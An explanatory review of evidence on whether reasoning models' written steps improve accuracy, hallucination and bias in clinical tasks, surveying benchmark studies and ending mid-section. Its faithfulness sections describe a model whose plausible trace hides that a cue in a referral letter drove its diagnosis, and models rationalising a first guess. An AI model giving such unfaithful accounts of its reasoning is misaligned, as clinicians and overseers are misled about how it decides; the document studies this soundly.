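# Do reasoning models' intermediate steps reduce hallucination and bias in clinical tasks?

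## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate steps before it answers. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked to diagnose a patient from their history, an ordinary model may begin with the name of a disease. A reasoning model first writes out its working, usually called the trace, in which it lists findings, compares candidate diagnoses and goes back over earlier points. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

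Advocates credit intermediate steps with four benefits in medicine: more correct answers, fewer invented facts, less bias, and reasons that a clinician can inspect. A model can gain one of these benefits without the others. For example, it might get more diagnoses right and still invent as many laboratory values as before. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write that intermediate steps improve "both accuracy and interpretability", but that recent work did not support the intuition that a model that thinks first should also be safer and more reliable. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, are more hopeful. They attribute invented clinical details and misplaced confidence partly to weak reasoning, and conclude that stronger reasoning is essential for reducing both.

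A good deal of published work relies on the idea that a reader can see a model's reasons in its steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 preprints from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention step-by-step reasoning, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how heavily they rely on the steps as an explanation. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the steps did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers, nearly twice the overall share, though that group is small and was selected by a keyword search.

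### How a model comes to write steps

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting changes the request to a language model but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. One version puts a few worked examples before the question, each with its steps written out. Another adds the sentence "Let's think step by step". A user can try either version with any language model, although small models often gain nothing from it.

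Developers usually make a reasoning model by training a finished chat model further, letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that turn out well. Wang and colleagues point out that the architecture hardly changes. They describe reward models that grade every step, and a simpler method that the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized with its R1 model, in which a short program checks the outcome and typically returns right or wrong. Ren and colleagues report that a medical model called AlphaMed was trained in this simpler way, using multiple-choice clinical questions and rule-based rewards alone. This kind of reward doesn't check whether the steps are medically true, so a trace that reaches the correct option through a false statement gets the same reward as one that reaches it through sound reasoning.

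Users of commercial models rarely see the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw steps. Users get a summary written by a different model or, by default on newer models, an empty field. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens of its hosted models and supplies summaries on request, and Google returns summaries of the "raw thoughts" of its Gemini models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do expose the full trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers what to do with it for the company's own open-weight family. A summary therefore shows a clinician how the model reached its answer only if it matches the trace and the trace matches whatever went on inside the model.

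### Hallucination and two kinds of bias

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact although it is false, or although neither the patient's record nor the medical evidence supports it. If a record lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that reports no known allergies contradicts the record. A reply that calls amoxicillin safe for people with that allergy may describe the patient correctly, but it is wrong about the drug. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a system that detects such errors, puts these in separate categories and adds another for invalid inferences from evidence that the model read correctly. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a checker for clinical documents, judges each sentence only against the individual patient's record. Its example of a wholly invented fact is an appendectomy that never took place. Nothing in the record contradicts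 the operation, so a checker can only detect that nothing supports it.

The number of hallucinations a study finds depends heavily on where it draws the line between inference and invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) accepts a statement that a trained clinician would reasonably infer from the symptoms, but never a specific drug or dose that is missing from the source facts. A grader who required literal support would count many of those inferences as errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses an even broader definition of hallucination that includes incomplete chains of reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that omissions should be counted separately. Otherwise, a model could improve its hallucination score just by writing less, even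 if it left out a fact as important as a penicillin allergy.

"Bias" covers two unrelated faults. One is demographic bias, a difference in output that a patient's sex, race or similar attribute causes and the clinical facts do not justify. Some differences are justified, since lower abdominal pain should raise the possibility of ectopic pregnancy in a 25-year-old woman but not in a 25-year-old man. Recommending a smaller dose of pain relief for the same fracture when only the patient's race has changed is bias. Researchers test for it with a counterfactual swap, changing one attribute of a vignette (a short written patient case) and keeping everything else the same.

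Cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, such as anchoring, in which an early impression outweighs later evidence. Studies have documented such errors in physicians, and they can harm all groups of patients equally. Written steps might well reduce cognitive bias without reducing demographic bias, since a model that works through the findings in order could avoid anchoring and still recommend fewer tests for women.

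### One diagnosis, two faulty traces

In an invented case, an 80-year-old woman who had hip surgery eleven days ago now has breathlessness, a swollen left calf and chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. Her chest X-ray is normal. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung.

In one run, the model correctly diagnoses the embolism, but its trace includes the false step "a normal chest X-ray confirms an embolism". An X-ray can be normal with an embolism, with asthma, or with nothing wrong. The trace therefore fails on step validity, which requires each written step to be medically true and to follow from what comes before it. The run would still get full credit on a test that marks only the diagnosis.

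In another run, the model again answers embolism, and every step in its trace is true: surgery and bed rest raise the risk of clots, a single swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg, and such a clot can travel to the lung and cause this pain. But the referral letter ended with the words "query embolism", which do not appear in the trace. When an experimenter deletes only those two words, the model answers pneumonia. The trace was unfaithful, because it did not reflect what determined the answer. It was also highly plausible, meaning that it would convince a reader, whether or not it was true or helped produce the answer. A specialist could check every step and find no mistake, and only the run without the two words exposed the letter's influence.

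Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements. Each step should be causally relevant, so a step fails if a researcher can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. The conclusion should depend on the steps. The trace should be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. The steps should also be sound, which is the same as step validity. They hedge on soundness, reasonably, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. If the false rule about X-rays did lead the model to the embolism, the trace with the false step was the faithful one.

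Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Deleting two words from a referral letter is one such proxy. It shows that the letter mattered to the answer, but not that the swollen calf played no part. Jiang and colleagues favour a graded measure of faithfulness because they consider a pass-or-fail standard unrealistic and of little practical use. They take this view from Jacovi and Goldberg, whom *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) credits with formalising the difference between faithful and plausible explanations.

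An unfaithful but true explanation can still do harm, because it can mislead a doctor about how the model will handle later patients. A doctor who has read several traces about swollen calves will expect the model to notice the next swollen calf, and will be unprepared when it instead follows a wrong guess in a referral letter. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that such explanations invite over-trust and can hide systematic errors. They are replying to the argument that a textbook rationale helps a doctor check a correct diagnosis, even if the model reached it by copying a similar case from its training data. That argument seems right for a single patient, provided the doctor does check.

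Papers in this area use "faithfulness" to mean different things. Work on hallucination often uses it for agreement between an output and the source document, which Wang and colleagues call input faithfulness to distinguish it from reasoning faithfulness. They also list a study that labels a case unfaithful when the answer is right but the process is wrong. By the definitions above, that study measures step validity.

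### Why steps might help and why they might harm

The patient with the embolism now needs a blood thinner, and the dose depends on her kidneys. She weighs 60 kg and her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, is 1.5 mg/dL. A standard formula estimates the clearance:

$$\frac{(140-80)\times 60}{72\times 1.5}\times 0.85 \approx 28 \text{ ml per minute}$$

The factor 0.85 applies because she is a woman. The recommended treatment dose of enoxaparin, a common choice, changes when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Writing down "28" splits one hard question into two easier ones, and every later token can draw on that number. Written steps can also be corrected. If the model omits the factor 0.85, it gets 33, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, but a later step can catch the error. Anthropic explains the benefit of thinking similarly, saying that a model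 that answers in a single pass has no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change its approach.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra computation that each added token gives the model, regardless of the token's content. Barez and colleagues point to experiments outside medicine in which meaningless filler improved performance. A rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that the content of the steps was responsible.

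The same features can also do harm. The model might not catch the forgotten factor, and the dose would then be wrong. Longer text also contains more claims. If one statement in fifty is false, a reply of five statements contains 0.1 false ones on average, and a trace of a hundred contains two. Those two count against the model only if the grader reads the trace. A model may also, in effect, settle on an answer first and then generate steps that justify it, in which case the extra text adds confidence to a first guess without testing it. Wang and colleagues say that orderly, fluent reasoning makes a hallucination harder to spot. They also cite work that links longer traces to more hallucination, although hard questions could cause both.

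The reliability of a long reasoning trace can depend heavily on checking. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.98, errors are independent, and any single error ruins the answer. All the steps of an $n$-step trace are then right with probability $0.98^n$, which is 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.55 for 30. If checking repairs 80% of errors, the chance that a step stays wrong falls from 0.02 to 0.004, and all 30 steps are right with probability $0.996^{30} \approx 0.89$, which is higher than for the unchecked 10-step trace. Checking has to repair about two in three errors for the 30-step trace to match the 0.82 of the unchecked 10-step trace.

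None of these assumptions holds in real traces. Errors cluster, because some cases are harder than others and because one misread value can make later steps wrong. If half of all cases are easy and produce no errors, while the other half produce errors at 4% per step, the average is still 2%, but 30 unchecked steps are all correct in 65% of cases instead of 55%. Many errors are also harmless, as the false remark about the X-ray may have been. Checking can also turn a correct step into a wrong one. The calculation doesn't compare the trace with answering immediately. If the model is right 50% of the time when it does that, even the unchecked 30-step trace is an improvement. The calculation also assumes that the answer comes from the steps. If a referral letter determined the diagnosis instead, the reliability of the steps doesn't affect the reliability of the answer.

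### Four comparisons, from strongest to weakest

Measuring the effect of intermediate steps means comparing results with and without them, and the evidence is stronger when the two conditions are otherwise similar. The first three comparisons below are matched because each uses the same model or two versions built on the same base.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What changes besides the steps |
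|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off in one model | Weights, case, question | Little, though a model trained to think may behave oddly without it |
| CoT prompt added or left out | Weights, case, question | The wording of the request |
| Reasoning-trained version against its base | Starting weights, case, question | Everything else the extra training taught |
| Two unrelated models | Case, question | Size, training data, developer, release date |

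Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off comes closest to isolating the effect of the trace, but providers increasingly don't allow it. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 among the models that reject requests to turn thinking off, and Google Cloud states the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. OpenAI offers an effort setting of "none" on some models. Where thinking can't be turned off, researchers can compare low effort with high effort, but this doesn't measure the effect of thinking compared with none. Researchers also need to check that a trace was produced when thinking was on, because Claude models in adaptive mode may skip it when a question looks simple.

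Comparing a model's answers with and without a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt gives weaker evidence, mainly because many chat models write some steps even without being asked. The added wording may also change the answer in other ways. The result applies to prompting, not to models already trained to write steps.

The extra training makes it hard to interpret a comparison between a reasoning-trained model and its base. Ren and colleagues describe medical models trained on reasoning traces that a stronger model wrote. Such a model may learn medical facts as well as the habit of writing steps, and either could raise its score. A hospital can compare unrelated models to find out which does better on a set of cases, but the comparison gives almost no evidence about why.

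Two matched rates, one with thinking and one without, are enough to measure a change in accuracy or hallucination. Bias requires four, because the question is whether the gap between two groups changes. Suppose a model without thinking recommends a cardiac referral for 60% of men and 50% of women in otherwise identical vignettes, and with thinking for 70% and 60%. If all of these patients needed the referral, the steps made the model more accurate for both groups but left the ten-point gap unchanged. None of these measurements shows whether the trace is faithful, meaning whether it discloses what produced the answer. To test that, an experimenter has to alter the case or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

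## Accuracy in mathematics, logic and diagnosis

The claim that written steps make language models more accurate began with school arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on word problems for schoolchildren. PaLM solved about 18% when the examples in the prompt showed only questions and answers, and about 57% when they also showed the working. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step", without any examples, raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Both papers also reported gains on symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words.

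Each comparison used the same model and problems, so the change of prompt must account for the gain. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tried CoT prompts on medical exam questions with models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. But diagnosis is not much like arithmetic, and Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gave reason to doubt that the benefit would carry over. They pooled results from more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Intermediate steps helped a good deal in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions that includes medical subjects, models did almost as well by answering directly, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

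If the same holds for patients, a CoT prompt should help a model calculate the enoxaparin dose for the woman with the embolism, because that takes a formula, but it should do little to help the model recognize the embolism from a swollen calf and chest pain.

Training a model to write intermediate steps improves its accuracy in mathematics even more than prompting it to do so. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) tests the largest Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The model scored 81.5% with its thinking mode on and 24.7% with it off. These are the developer's own figures, but the weights and the problems were identical. None of the comparisons below shows a gap that large for diagnosis.

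### Why checkable answers favour training on steps

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and in mathematics an automatic check of the final number can grade millions of attempts with little computation and almost no error. In their paper on *OncoCoT*, a dataset of cancer decisions, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the progress in mathematics and programming mainly to checks of this kind. Medical decisions lack such checks because a treatment plan is judged by what happens to the patient over the following months or years. Even then, no one sees what a different plan would have done.

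Developers of medical models therefore train on exam questions, which do have an answer key. A key with five options is a weaker check than a number, however. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer, while the other half go astray and land on an answer at random. With five options, a fifth of the stray attempts are right by luck:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 0.17$$

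About one rewarded medical trace in six is then unsound. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the share is about one in a thousand. These estimates assume that unsound reasoning reaches answers at random, which it doesn't. A tempting wrong option would lower the medical figure, and a give-away in the question's wording would raise it. Even so, the reward is clearly better at selecting good steps in mathematics.

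Yang and colleagues similarly criticize a common way of building training data, in which a model writes many reasoning traces and the developer keeps those that end on the correct option. In their alternative, a model sees a cancer case only up to a certain decision, writes its reasoning and answer, and then revises both based on what the doctors did next and how the patient fared.

### The *Science* study of o1

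Most early evidence on diagnosis came from exam questions. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint, argued that such questions are highly constrained, that models already do very well on them, and that their relation to real practice is unclear. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the finished study in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave free-text tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly released reasoning model, and compared it with GPT-4 and hundreds of clinicians.

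Their first experiment used difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with the final diagnosis. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 cases and ranked it first in 52%. Some of these cases might have been in the model's training data, so the team compared its results on cases published before and after that data ended. It scored 79.8% on the older cases and 73.5% on the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also chose the right test to order next in 87.5% of 136 cases.

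Four of the results allow a direct comparison with GPT-4:

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or very close diagnosis, 70 journal cases | 88.6% | 72.9% | Not tested on this subset |
| Perfect score for the written-up reasoning, 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Senior 28 of 80, trainee 16 of 72 |
| Management decisions, 5 cases, median score | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
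| Diagnosis in 6 unpublished cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4 was by far the largest on the management cases, at 41 points after adjusting for repeated answers to the same case. On the unpublished cases, the same kind of analysis gives an advantage of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19.0 to 27.7, so it is unclear whether o1-preview was better. GPT-4 had already done well on those cases, which left little room for improvement. The fifth experiment asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and the two models did about equally well, except that o1-preview did much better on one case of possible heart disease. o1-preview also wasn't significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

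The abstract's claim that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is slightly stronger than the results support. On the six unpublished cases, the model scored 20.2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but the interval for that difference just includes zero.

The emergency-department study is the most realistic part. It used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at triage, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission. The o1 model, GPT-4o and two senior physicians each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told who had written them, and in most cases said they could not tell. At triage, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 patients, against 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission the counts were 62, 60 and 53. The model's lead was widest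 when there was least information. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, so individual scores are not very reliable, though this wouldn't obviously favour the model.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but called the first sentence of its press release too optimistic. That sentence said the model beat doctors in emergency-room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend more on triage and immediate treatment than on the exact diagnosis.

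None of the experiments shows how much of o1's advantage comes from its intermediate steps. The team never ran o1 without its trace, and GPT-4 is an older model whose scores on these tasks mostly come from earlier studies. In the emergency department, o1 and GPT-4o were tested on the same patients and scored by the same graders, and o1 did better or about as well at each stage. But the two models may also differ in their training data and in much else that OpenAI hasn't published. The 78 perfect scores for reasoning were for the explanation in o1's reply, which is separate from the trace that OpenAI withholds.

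A study of more models found a smaller advantage. Rao and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open*, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that the researchers, at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, revealed each case in stages. Medical students scored the output at every stage. The clinical reference service epocrates summarized the study as finding that models optimized for reasoning beat earlier versions, but that the improvements were "incremental, not transformative". This comparison, too, is between different models.

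### Exam questions and closely related models

Some tests on exam questions come much nearer to a matched comparison. Bazoge (2026), in *MediQAl*, gave questions from French medical examinations to 14 models, including three pairs that consist of an ordinary model and a reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o had sorted the questions by whether they ask for factual understanding or for reasoning in several steps. A manual review of 858 labels found 8.4% of them wrong. These are the scores on questions with a single correct option:

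| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Understanding questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 65.0% → 74.8% | 54.6% → 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 66.2% → 69.1% | 58.7% → 63.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B → its version trained on R1's traces | 46.6% → 46.0% | 38.3% → 49.2% |

All three reasoning models gained more on the reasoning questions than on the recall questions, as Sprague and colleagues' results would suggest. The OpenAI pair shows the biggest gains but is also the least well matched, since the company hasn't disclosed how o3 relates to GPT-4o. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base, and the Llama pair differs only by the additional training. Llama's recall score didn't change, while its reasoning score rose eleven points. The additional training could have taught the model other things as well, but new medical knowledge would probably have helped with both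 kinds of question.

When models had to write a short answer in their own words, however, the average gain was 18.8 points on reasoning questions and 16.6 on understanding questions, so recall seems to have improved almost as much as reasoning. A Gemini model graded these answers against the official ones. It may have scored reasoning models' replies higher because they were fuller, although Bazoge's prompt instructed it to compare content.

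Long traces also caused failures. Bazoge stopped the open-source reasoning models at 8,192 tokens, when many were still writing their steps and had given no answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's traces got 8.3% of the single-answer questions right, well below the 19% expected from random guessing. When several options were correct, the 70-billion-parameter version got slightly more questions completely right than ordinary Llama, 20.8% against 18.5%, but with partial credit it scored much lower, 38.1 against 60.3. A higher limit would presumably remove part of the loss, but answers would take longer.

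Smaller models can lose accuracy from this kind of training even when such a strict limit is not the obvious cause. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* compares models of about 8 billion parameters on four sets of medical questions, after further training on each. Llama 3.1 averaged 44.7%, while DeepSeek's version, trained on R1's reasoning traces, averaged 42.0%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model of the same size, averaged 48.6%. Training on a general model's traces lowered accuracy slightly and training on medical ones raised it, which suggests that the medical content explains at least part of the gain.

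Ren and colleagues provide a check on that suggestion by comparing several medical models built on Llama 3.1 with the original on eight question sets. HuatuoGPT-o1 raised the average from 51.5% to 57.8%. UltraMedical, which Bazoge classes as an ordinary model, raised it to 57.9%. The comparison is imperfect because UltraMedical's training material also included reasoning written by a stronger model. Even so, HuatuoGPT-o1's six-point gain may have nothing to do with its intermediate steps.

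Varying the reasoning effort of a single model avoids the differences in training that complicate comparisons between models. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 and its two smaller versions at low, medium and high effort on questions about eye disease. Moving from low to high effort raised accuracy from 95.0% to 96.5% for GPT-5, from 92.7% to 94.2% for GPT-5-mini, and from 77.3% to 83.1% for GPT-5-nano. The confidence intervals overlap for all three models. If the gains are real, GPT-5 made 30% fewer errors (35 per thousand questions instead of 50), a reduction similar to GPT-5-nano's 26% despite the smaller rise in accuracy. The study did not test GPT-5 without reasoning.

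A CoT prompt can also make a medical model less accurate. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the prompt than with direct answers on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The scoring program couldn't read 2.1% of the longer CoT replies, compared with 1.4% of direct answers, but the loss would still be 5 points even if all the extra unreadable replies were correct. Shuffling the options changed the model's choice on 59.1% of questions, and it picked option A 45.9% of the time, although A was right only 32.2% of the time. A model that relies this much on position has little reliable knowledge to reason from, so this result shouldn't be generalized to frontier models.

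The results on exam questions therefore include losses as well as gains. The largest gains come from pairs of models that differ in more than their use of intermediate steps, or from questions that need several inferences. These results support the general claim less strongly than o1's scores against doctors might suggest, but they fit the older finding that steps help most on problems that have to be worked out.

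### When the answer options change

Multiple-choice questions help a model by giving it a list that includes the right answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) measures how much this helps by asking twelve models the same 2,576 medical questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 31.3 points lower on average without the options, and the drop was significant for every model. Models with medical training depended on the options more than general models did. The options also inflated the smaller models' scores, bringing them much closer to those of the large models.

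Reasoning models also seem to lose accuracy when the answer options are removed, though the drop can be much smaller. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on 162 vignettes. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 86.4% with options to 80.9% without, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.7% to 88.9%. The difference between these drops and the 31-point drop shouldn't be credited to the steps, because the questions were different, physicians accepted clear synonyms of the right diagnosis, and the study didn't test an ordinary model. Bajwa and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to have longer traces, and they suspect overthinking. But as with hallucination and trace length, hard cases could cause both the errors and the extra steps.

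In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician judged that 68 of the altered questions still had a defensible answer. In the paper's example, the correct option had been reassurance. A model that works out why the patient needs no treatment should reject the treatments on offer, while one that relies only on learned word associations will pick the option it has most often seen with similar cases.

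All six models did worse on the altered questions. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3, a non-reasoning model, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The article's text and table differ on which of those three models had which drop, but in both versions the reasoning models lost the least accuracy.

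The experiment is often relevant to claims about reasoning models, but it doesn't compare answers given with and without intermediate steps. Bedi and colleagues gave every model a CoT prompt, so GPT-4o and Llama also wrote out their working before choosing an answer. Prompted steps evidently weren't enough to protect them. Training may have taught R1 and o3-mini to check each option more thoroughly, but a comparison of two reasoning models with four unrelated ordinary ones on 68 questions is weak evidence for that.

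A model that truly reasons could still score lower on the modified questions, because they are harder. Bedi and colleagues hold that its score should be the same on both versions, since the medicine hasn't changed. But to pick "none of the other answers", a test-taker has to be confident that every other option is wrong, which is harder than recognizing a right one. Exam questions also tend to ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step, which encourages a choice among the options given. Doctors would probably lose some points too, though the study didn't test any. Because all the models faced the same added difficulty, the gap between them is more informative than the drop itself.

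A related test suggests that a newer reasoning model still has this problem. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) took questions that come with a medical image and replaced their wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When GPT-5 could see the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easier to rule out. Without the image, its score fell from 37.7% on the original options to 20%, the level of chance, after all four wrong options were replaced. If GPT-5 had been working out the answer from the text, easier alternatives should have helped it. Much of its original score without the image must therefore have come from the familiar set of options.

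### Judging how a new finding shifts a diagnosis

In script concordance tests, which medical schools use to train and assess clinical judgement, test-takers judge how one more fact should change a doctor's mind. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the format as a test of data interpretation under uncertainty. A question gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds a finding, whereas most exam questions give all the facts at once. For the woman with the swollen calf, the hypothesis might be pulmonary embolism and the new finding a normal chest X-ray. The test-taker rates whether the finding makes the hypothesis much less likely, less likely, neither less nor more likely, more likely or much more likely.

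*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, because experienced doctors legitimately differ. Usually, the panel's most popular rating earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to their votes. If six of ten experts say that the X-ray changes nothing and three say that it makes an embolism less likely, "less likely" earns half a point. A model that treats the X-ray as proof against an embolism earns nothing, even if its final diagnosis would have been right.

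*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2025) gave such tests to ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 68%, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, came second at about 64%, ahead of the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The models matched or exceeded medical students in several comparisons but fell short of senior trainees and specialists. They chose the extreme ratings too often and seldom rated a finding as making no difference.

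Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could plausibly encourage that habit. It rewards traces that end on the right option, and treating each finding as a clue is more likely to lead there than ignoring it, because most details in exam questions matter. But ordinary models also chose extremes, and GPT-4o's good result may be due as much to its general training as to the absence of a trace. The study weakens the simple claim that reasoning models weigh evidence better, but it does not show that the steps made them weigh it worse. Its result is also consistent with the probability estimates in the *Science* study, where o1-preview improved little on GPT-4.

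### From exam questions to hospital data

Real patients' cases are also harder because nobody has selected the relevant facts. For MR-Bench, Ren and colleagues drew 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from an American hospital. In one task, the model fills in drugs hidden from a prescription list. In the other, it chooses the procedures the patient needed. Each question has eight options, several of which may be right, and many of the wrong drugs are known to interact badly with the right ones.

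GPT-5 had the highest average on MR-Bench, at 64.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 61.3%. Both scored higher on procedures than on drugs, where neither exceeded 55%. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, averaged 66.0% on exam questions but 43.6% on MR-Bench. Part of that drop comes from the format, since choosing several correct options out of eight is harder than choosing one out of four or five. The scores are also hard to interpret because the answer key records what the hospital did, and another hospital might reasonably have prescribed a different drug. Even so, they are too low for exam results to be treated as a measure of skill on the ward.

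Improvements on exams didn't reliably transfer to MR-Bench either. The medical reasoning model m1, built on Qwen2.5, scored 9.6% higher than its base model on exam questions but 3.2% lower on MR-Bench. HuatuoGPT-o1's training method raised Llama 3.1's score on the hospital tasks by 31% but Qwen2.5's by only 1.5%. Qwen2.5 started out much stronger, so the method seems to have added something to Llama that Qwen2.5 already had. UltraMedical, the ordinary medical model, scored 44% higher than Llama, a larger gain than HuatuoGPT-o1's. These results suggest that what a model was trained on predicts its performance on hospital tasks better than whether it writes steps.

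OncoEval, the test that Yang and colleagues made from their cancer cases, has no answer options. A model recommends examinations, makes a diagnosis or plans treatment, and another language model compares its recommendations with what the original doctors did. No model got above 46% accuracy on any task. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored below the company's non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 on all three tasks: 21.7% against 27.6% for examinations, 33.0% against 39.8% for diagnosis, and 41.4% against 45.0% for treatment.

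The details make that look less like a failure of reasoning. o3 recommended 72% of the examinations the doctors had ordered, while GPT-4.1 recommended 62%. But only 24% of o3's suggestions matched the record, compared with 34% of GPT-4.1's, and every extra item lowers the accuracy score. o3 also missed less and proposed more in diagnosis and treatment. Some of its additional tests would have wasted money or burdened the patient, and others may have been sensible tests that these doctors didn't order. Qwen2.5-14B and the version DeepSeek trained on R1's traces are a better-matched pair. Accuracy differed between them by at most 1.5 points on any task, and the trained version did better on two tasks and worse on one.

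Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that varies the steps in the training data much more directly. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same cancer cases in different ways, with identical settings, and averaged its precision, recall and accuracy:

| Training data | Examinations | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.5 | 44.2 | 39.6 |
| Questions and answers without steps | 30.1 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
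| Steps kept if they led to the right answer | 33.2 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
| Steps revised in light of later events | 35.0 | 44.6 | 50.1 |

Training on steps as well as answers improved results on every task compared with training on answers alone, and revising the steps against the patient's later history improved every task further. For treatment, the two gains together came to almost nine points. This is among the better evidence that the content of medical steps matters, because filler of the same length could hardly explain why revised steps worked better than unrevised ones. However, the revision also changed the answers in the training data, so the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

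Diagnosis improved least. The best version beat the original model by only 0.4 points, and training on answers alone lowered accuracy. The original was already a reasoning model, so training it to answer without steps may simply have disrupted reasoning that the other versions kept. The written steps made the most difference on treatment. A treatment plan has to combine the stage of the cancer, earlier therapies and the patient's general condition, whereas the diagnosis may already be plain from the pathology report. Treatment planning is in this way similar to the arithmetic problems on which CoT prompting was first used.

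## Tests on patient records and clinical notes

Hospital records are full of abbreviations, copied paragraphs and outdated diagnoses, and much of the work on them is finding something a doctor already wrote. A hospital might use a language model to list every drug in a discharge letter or give each diagnosis its billing code. These tasks are less like arithmetic than treatment planning is, so intermediate steps might help less or even make the results worse.

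Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*. They gave 95 language models 87 tasks made from patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task under two prompts. One asked for only the answer, in a set format, and the other, a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, asked the model to work step by step and then answer in the same format. Only the final answer counted towards the score.

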